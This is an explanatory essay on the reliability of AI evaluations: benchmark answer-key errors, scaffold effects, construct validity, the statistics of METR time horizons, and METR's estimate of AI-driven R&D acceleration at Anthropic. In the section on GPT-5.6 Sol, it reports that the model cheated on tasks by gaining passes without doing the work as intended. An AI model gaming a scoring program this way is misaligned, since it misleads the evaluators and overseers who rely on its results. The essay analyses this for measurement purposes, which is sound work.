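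The worst-case formula allowed for such a rise, but also for many other outcomes. About 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, so a score of 52.4% was compatible with anything from 17% to 91% on the sound ones. But the problems are designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, and a model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer key by accident. The errors should therefore nearly always have lowered the score, which puts the true rate close to the upper limit of 91%. The corrected score of 87.7% is consistent with this.

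Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the research-level problems, rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the later score at about 75%. The earlier score corresponds to 17 of the 48 unpublished problems. Removing 7 problems and correcting 12 could have raised it to at most 29 of 41, or 71%, and only if the model solved every corrected problem. Some of the increase therefore probably came from chance differences between runs or from changes in how Epoch ran the test.

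GPT-5.5 could solve about twice as many of these research problems as the old scores indicated, which was only about a third. Conclusions about which models were clearly ahead mostly still held after the correction, but very close contests remained undecided. On Tiers 1–3, the secondary leaderboard had GPT-5.5 Pro 0.7 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Epoch AI ranked Fable 5 first. Each score had an uncertainty of about two points on the secondary leaderboard.

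OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems, so Epoch AI also checked whether OpenAI's models did better on those, and reported the results in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the check was not very sensitive. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the 95% interval for the difference on Tiers 1–3 runs from about 5 points worse to 25 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The check also used the uncorrected problems, and the two groups may have contained different shares of faulty ones.

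Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark of 68 problems that had no known solution in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before that date cannot have memorised one. For models trained on later data, Epoch can leave out the problems that mathematicians or other models solved before that data was collected.

### The agent program and other settings

A score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. On programming tasks, a model works through an agent program, or scaffold, which gives it tools and passes its commands to the computer. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch ran SWE-bench Verified with three scaffolds, the choice of scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

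Companies that host a model can introduce errors too. Epoch tested GLM-4.6 on science questions through 15 providers, and the scores ranged from about 80% to below 40%, although the model was supposed to be the same. Some providers cut answers short or passed on the wrong settings. These are faults in the measuring chain, like the loose cable at OPERA, and an evaluator who used only one provider might not notice them.

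Running two models on the same scaffold cancels only part of its effect in the comparison, because some models gain more from a given scaffold than others. Suppose a better scaffold accounted for 15 points of the last system's 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Without those points, the system would in the worst case have solved 50% of the sound tasks, still more than the first system's 33%. If the scaffold accounted for 30 points, the worst case would fall to 29%, and we could no longer conclude that the model had improved. Fifteen points is the largest effect Epoch reported on a similar benchmark, but the effect could be larger. Someone who wants to measure the whole system rather than the model alone can count a better scaffold as part of the progress.

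### Whether scores track the abilities they are named after

Even with sound items and a fixed set-up, a benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests. One item in BBQ, a test of social bias, pairs the statement that Maria and John often go to the gym together with the question of who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased, or because it reasons poorly.

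Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked 56 benchmarks for such problems by running 53 models on them. They labelled each benchmark with the ability or property its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order, and a reasoning benchmark and a bias benchmark should agree less. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings depended on how the models formatted their answers, leaving 48.

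Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed among themselves. A second analysis predicted models' answers to individual questions, using either one ability score per model for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores hardly improved the predictions for pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. They helped most for pairs that measured refusal of harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, so the method can detect a difference. That difference is easy to detect, though, because models that do well on one of these tests tend to do badly on the other.

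Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. For refusal and bias, some correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative, so a developer could make a model look better or worse by choosing a different benchmark. Benchmark design also strongly affected the rankings. A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label.

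The average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A better score may therefore mean only that the model reads the question more carefully. Desai and colleagues note that the accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

The researchers acknowledge that safety benchmarks may agree weakly because "bias" covers several distinct properties, each of which one benchmark measures well. The strong agreement among capability benchmarks is also ambiguous, because the researchers did not remove the effect of general ability. Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so two distinct abilities can produce the same ranking. To tell reasoning from knowledge, evaluators would need models that are strong in one and weak in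 the other. The findings held both for the 27 models released before October 2024 and for the 26 released later, so the newer models did not provide that contrast. A higher score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore better evidence that a model has improved than that its reasoning in particular has improved.

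## METR's time horizons: an uncertain level and a steadier trend

If one AI system scores 80% on a benchmark and another scores 40% on a harder one, the scores do not show which system is better, or by how much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures AI ability in units of time. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then estimates the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, called the 50% time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR knows how fast horizons have grown much more precisely than how long the latest ones are.

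### From human times to a horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, that take people from about a second to about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR sets these times. METR times programmers, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one programmer succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate.

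The AI system gets the same instructions and usually attempts each task eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t. If t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The other number, β, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both separately for each system.

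For Opus 4.6, h was 12 hours, and the curve reached 80% at about 70 minutes, so β was about 0.6. The success rate therefore falls only from 60% at 6 hours to 40% at 24 hours. Because the curve is so flat, an error of ten percentage points in the success rate on long tasks can double or halve the horizon.

Repeating attempts at the same tasks does little to reduce this error. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts at the same task were independent, a system would pass them all or fail them all in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%, so a second attempt at a task adds much less information than a new task would. METR accounts for this in its confidence intervals by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

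### When a system solves the longest tasks

Suppose a system passes ten out of ten independent tasks that take people 24 hours. Its success rate at that length is probably above 74%, by the calculation behind the rule of three, so its horizon is probably longer than 24 hours. But a horizon of 100 hours or 10,000 hours would fit the ten passes, so the results set no upper limit on the horizon.

Opus 4.6 came close to this situation. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. The upper limit of its estimated time horizon, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on extending the curve beyond the data. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

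METR saw a similar change when it left out its public tasks, about 15% of the suite. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few optimisation tasks that the model had solved far more often than its predecessor. Memorised answers could also have caused this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

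Results on very easy tasks also affect the estimate. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a pass, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) also warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because improving on tasks that a system rarely solves can lower the 80% horizon.

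METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The lower end of the interval is still informative because it is more than twice the 3 hours that Lee gives for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Adding longer tasks lets METR measure longer time horizons. The interval for Opus 4.5 originally ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to a comment on *How to game the METR plot*. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent systems. Much longer tasks would be expensive to add because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. A single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000,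 and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off to do it.

### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks by obtaining a pass without doing the work as intended. The estimate was 11.3 hours if these attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as passes.

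Which of these rules is best depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how often the system does the work as asked should count cheating as failure. But if the system cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly, this rule understates its ability. Leaving out cheating attempts assumes the system would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as passes measures how often the system can satisfy the scoring program.

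The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which corresponds to at least a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. By comparison, the interval's upper end is 13 times its lower end for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 times for Mythos Preview. An interval calculated under one rule does not include the estimates from the others, so readers need to know the rule as well as the interval.

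### Why a shared error leaves the trend unchanged

Suppose METR overstates every horizon by the same factor k. If two systems have true horizons H₁ and H₂, the measured values are kH₁ and kH₂, and their ratio is still H₂/H₁. If the second system came out m months after the first, the doubling time is

m / log₂(H₂/H₁),

which does not contain k. For example, if the true horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, it doubles four times, or once every 4 months. If METR overstates both values by a factor of two, it measures 2 hours and 32 hours, which is also four doublings. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, the line moves up but keeps its slope.

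An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out of the trend. If METR measures the first system's horizon correctly and overstates the second's by a factor of two, the horizon seems to grow from 1 hour to 32 instead of 16. That is five doublings in 16 months, or one every 3.2 months instead of every 4. More generally, if the measured horizon is kH^γ, where H is the true horizon and k and γ are constants, the measured doubling time is the true one divided by γ, which is 5/4 in this example.

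METR corrected an error of this kind in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which flattened every curve slightly and lengthened the estimated horizons of the strongest systems. Removing the penalty reduced the estimates for recent systems by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14½ hours to 12.

Random errors in the human times can also become a systematic error for the longest tasks. METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task whose length is overestimated by chance is more likely to be counted among the longest, so the recorded lengths of those tasks are probably too high on average. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the human times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated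 back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the adjustment very uncertain, but found no substantial effect on systems before Opus 4.5.

The table shows what these changes do to a rough doubling time calculated from only two systems, with the earlier system's horizon held fixed.

| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Horizon (hours) | Doubling time since GPT-4 (months) | Doubling time since GPT-5 (months) |
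|---|---|---|---|
| Before the March correction | 14.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| After the correction | 12.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Also adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The horizon falls by almost half, but the doubling time since GPT-4 increases by only about 14% because the error is spread over seven doublings. The doubling time since GPT-5 increases by about 70%. The measurements can therefore show how fast horizons grew over three years, but not whether growth sped up in the six months before February 2026. Lee likewise concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

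### Independent reanalyses

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans reduces an AI system's odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and used the same curve shape for all 26 AI systems. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. A system therefore needs much less improvement to get from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

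On all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used, their two models predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard curve did. The gains came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems lay outside METR's intervals. The estimates for the strongest systems hardly changed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

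They also scored each system's ability without converting task difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from their own model did. METR's steady trend may therefore describe growth in ability on these tasks more accurately than growth in task length measured in human time. Both sets of figures come from the same attempts, so their agreement does not test whether the attempts or the tasks were sound.

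*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) examined the human times instead of the curve. METR uses only successful human attempts and treats the resulting time as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

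Even if the correction for failed attempts were 28% for GPT-4 and 47% for Opus 4.6, it would add only 0.2 doublings to the 7.5 between them, a change of less than 3%. The factor of 2.3 applies to every horizon, so it cancels when two models are compared.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might not cancel out, because METR had not published the necessary data. If stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easier ones, and METR would have underestimated the growth. AI wrote almost all of the post's code, but ErnestScribbler published it, so others can check it.

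The choice of period has changed the doubling time more than any of these corrections has. In January 2026 METR gave a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024, but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A single doubling time summarises a period well only if growth was steady throughout.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people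 about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

The new doubling time is 10% shorter than the earlier figure of about four months. This is not good evidence of acceleration, because ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times could produce a difference about that large. Longer tasks should allow a better upper limit on the horizon. But if the human times for those tasks are estimates, there may be larger errors at the top of the scale, where errors don't cancel.

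The update also included tasks that test judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program can mark such work, so the results depend on reviewers' opinions. Modest disagreements between reviewers could change a close result, but they would be unlikely to explain why the staff found none of the designs useful.

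### Whether the tasks resemble real work

The strongest dispute is about construct validity. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He cites differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself lists: every task can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

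If METR's programmers were uniformly faster than typical ones, that would not change the trend. But if developers train their systems on tasks with automatic scoring, performance may improve faster on those tasks than on real work. METR has found similar growth on other benchmarks. Witkin replies, in a comment quoted by Transformer, that those benchmarks have many of the same faults and that developers train heavily for them too, so their agreement is weak evidence.

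How long a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that another team found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If success hardly depends on task length, we learn little about what a system can do from the point where the curve crosses 50%.

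Developers have begun to publish data on their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates 80% time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These are 41 and 33 times shorter than the horizons he gets by extrapolating METR's results with Epoch AI's general capability index. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

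Part of the gap comes from different definitions of task length. METR's programmers are skilled but often lack experience with the specific problem, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. An 80% horizon on real work is also very sensitive to flawed requests. If 10% of requests are impossible, a system must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, but the size of that adjustment is uncertain.

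The gap is smaller at 50%. The Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If we fit the type of curve METR uses to these figures, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. If the later figures are from October, the horizon doubled every five months.

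This calculation is rough, because it uses only two points on each curve and extends the curve to shorter tasks. It suggests a horizon about one-eighteenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, but a trend only somewhat slower than METR's. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the figures understate progress. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so no single horizon describes all of this work.

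### Questions the series can answer

METR's results show that AI systems have improved greatly at software tasks that a program can score. Even if we take the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, and divide it by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the horizon is still more than 30 times the 4 minutes estimated for GPT-4. That would imply a doubling about every seven months.

The published intervals often don't show which of two close competitors is ahead. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but its interval includes GPT-5.2's estimate of roughly 6 hours. METR calculates each system's interval separately, although both attempted the same tasks. Comparing them task by task could cancel much of the error that comes from the choice of tasks, and might show a difference that the separate intervals do not.

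A time horizon also does not show when during a task a system is likely to fail. Success rates might fall slowly as tasks get longer because a system that gets through the first hours becomes less likely to fail, or because some long tasks are easy throughout. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the curve of success against task length cannot by itself distinguish these explanations, but that repeated attempts at the same tasks can, under assumptions that METR's data do not verify.

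An error in the level has a limited effect on forecasts. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 160 hours, about a month of work, in just over seven months. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the current value would move that date by about four months. The bigger uncertainty is whether the trend will continue. In Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four trend shapes fit the past results equally well but diverge strongly afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian add that for tasks longer than those in the suite they analysed, difficulty might rise steeply or level off, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes.

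## Measuring whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this brings the next model sooner, and that model helps even more, progress could keep accelerating and leave less time to notice dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching precautions to its models' abilities, therefore attaches consequences to a large acceleration, and the company discusses the threshold as a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double in its public risk report of August 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

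Nobody can rerun the past year at Anthropic without AI to see how much slower research would have been, so the available evidence comes from asking staff, timing individual programmers and tracking benchmark scores.

### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

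Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes, while the developers thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

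Asking more developers would not have removed this error, because it was systematic. Dividing later self-reports by 1.5 would not reliably correct them, because that factor comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025. Someone who supervises several AI agents at once may misjudge the time saved by a different amount.

### Tasks that developers kept out of the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The table gives the results that METR (2026) published in February, with the times also converted into speeds.

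| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval | Speed with AI relative to speed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with AI having no effect on speed. They would also exclude a doubling, since the highest value in either is a speedup of 1.61 times, but METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

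Suppose a developer has 70 tasks that take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and another 30 that take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the 70, the trial finds a saving of 10%. All 100 tasks would take 1,300 hours by hand and 690 with AI, a saving of 47%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks but gives no information about the ones the developer kept back.

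METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants did not finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Participants who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to record the time spent on each task.

METR thinks the estimates are probably too low and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". It is considering a design in which each developer uses AI for every task or for none. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, because people willing to work without AI become harder to find as the tools become more useful.

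### What Anthropic's staff reported

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a May review, METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and possibly leading, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

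METR judged that the evidence Anthropic presented did not establish Anthropic's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. They answered informal polls on the messaging service Slack by adding emoji reactions, and METR gave the polls little weight.

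Even if the figure of 12 were right, the company's overall progress could have sped up by much less. Suppose a 100-day research project consists of 50 days of desk work and 50 days of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the desk work 12 times as fast, the project takes 50 + 50/12, or about 54 days, which is 1.85 times as fast. If the desk work took no time at all, the project would still take 50 days, so the pace would only double.

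This calculation assumes that the researchers do the same projects as before. Brinsa reports that one of them told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. The researcher said they now try far more ideas. If some of those extra ideas turn out well, the company may gain more than the time saved on any one project.

### The growth of benchmark scores

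METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of studying the company's internal data and on interviews with about 15 employees. It relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so two AI models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

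METR found that Anthropic's model scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, they would rise nearly as much in one year as they previously did in two.

As with time horizons, an error that multiplies every score by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two rates of progress, but an error that stretches only part of the scale does. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 70% to 80% in one year and from 80% to 90% in the next. Progress was steady in percentage points, but the second gain is 1.5 times as large as the first in the logarithm of the odds of success, which many ability scales use.

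METR therefore tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not include this uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the ratio was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

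The result also depends on the period chosen for comparison. METR compared growth from March 2024 to October 2025 with growth since then. Anyone who picks a break date after seeing the scores is likely to pick one that makes the change look large. A slow period just before the break also makes the change look larger. Suppose the index normally rises 10 points a year, but rose 8 a year before the break and 15.2 a year after it. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one but only about 1.5 times the normal one. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

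### Models the public has not seen

Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 when it released its model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

The unreleased models help distinguish faster growth from a single jump. If one unusually good model raises the scores by 9 points and growth then continues at the old rate of 10 points a year, the total after a year is 19 points, the same as with steady growth at 1.9 times the old rate. But if there was only a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate. In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that a jump at Claude Mythos could explain the results from the public models alone. The unreleased models kept improving too fast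 for that explanation.

METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so this evidence depends on scores Anthropic supplied. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the finding.

METR's overall judgment was less precise than its statistical interval. Most of the staff involved thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but some disagreed, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to "well-specified tasks", which Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain are tasks that a program or a language model can grade. They add that progress on messier work may have been slower. METR also thinks its estimate may be too low because it may have given too little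 weight to the further automation of research.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A company's progress can accelerate for reasons other than help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method like the one behind these models can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

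METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computation used to train models, had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

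Let a be today's pace divided by the earlier pace, and s the share of the increase that came from AI. If we add only AI's contribution to the earlier pace, the result is

1 + s(a − 1).

With a = 1.9 and s = 0.8, this gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. If Anthropic stopped using AI today, it would keep the other 20% of the increase, so its pace would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the earlier one. AI therefore makes today's research 1.9/1.18, or 1.61, times as fast as it would be without AI. The table repeats both calculations for other values of a, using METR's 80% throughout.

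| Total acceleration | Earlier pace plus AI's contribution | Today's pace relative to today's pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low value in METR's judgment) | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.5 (lower end of the interval) | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 1.9 (estimate) | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2.8 (upper end of the interval) | 2.44 | 2.06 |
| 3.0 (high value in METR's judgment) | 2.60 | 2.14 |

For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total acceleration would have to be 2.25 by the first calculation and 2.67 by the second, both of which are inside METR's interval. If AI's share was 60%, the estimates fall to 1.54 and 1.40, and if it was 100%, both are 1.9.

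The calculation leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025. If AI had already made research 10% faster in the earlier period, the figure of 1.61 would rise to about 1.74. The answer therefore depends on two choices that more precise benchmark scores would not settle: whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only AI's part, and which period or hypothetical alternative it uses for comparison.

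### Close to two, on an unknown side

There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated. Without acceleration the ratio would be 1, which METR's interval excludes, and every alternative analysis also gave a ratio above 1, though the lowest was only 1.1. It is much less clear whether the ratio has reached 2, because the estimate is 1.9 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Subtracting the other causes of acceleration makes it more likely that AI's own contribution is below 2, but it could still be above.

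Anthropic and METR described this evidence differently. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version said only that AI had not yet made research twice as fast. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also said the public report understated the acceleration.

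METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of a catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

After reading the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a comment quoted by thezvi that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". Her conclusion may be right, but the published figures do not establish it. In September, when METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had asked whether research at Anthropic was "dramatically accelerated", but it stated that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies (METR, 2026).

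Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. AI was speeding up research, he wrote, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands in relation to the policy.

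### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR decided on its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. METR wrote that, because of the removals, readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

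Outsiders found many of the errors in the earlier cases because they had the data. Roberts needed Dayton Miller's original readings to show that the drift was not linear, and Gelman and Carpenter needed the separate validation counts to question the specificity of the Santa Clara test. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the data behind the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. METR also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

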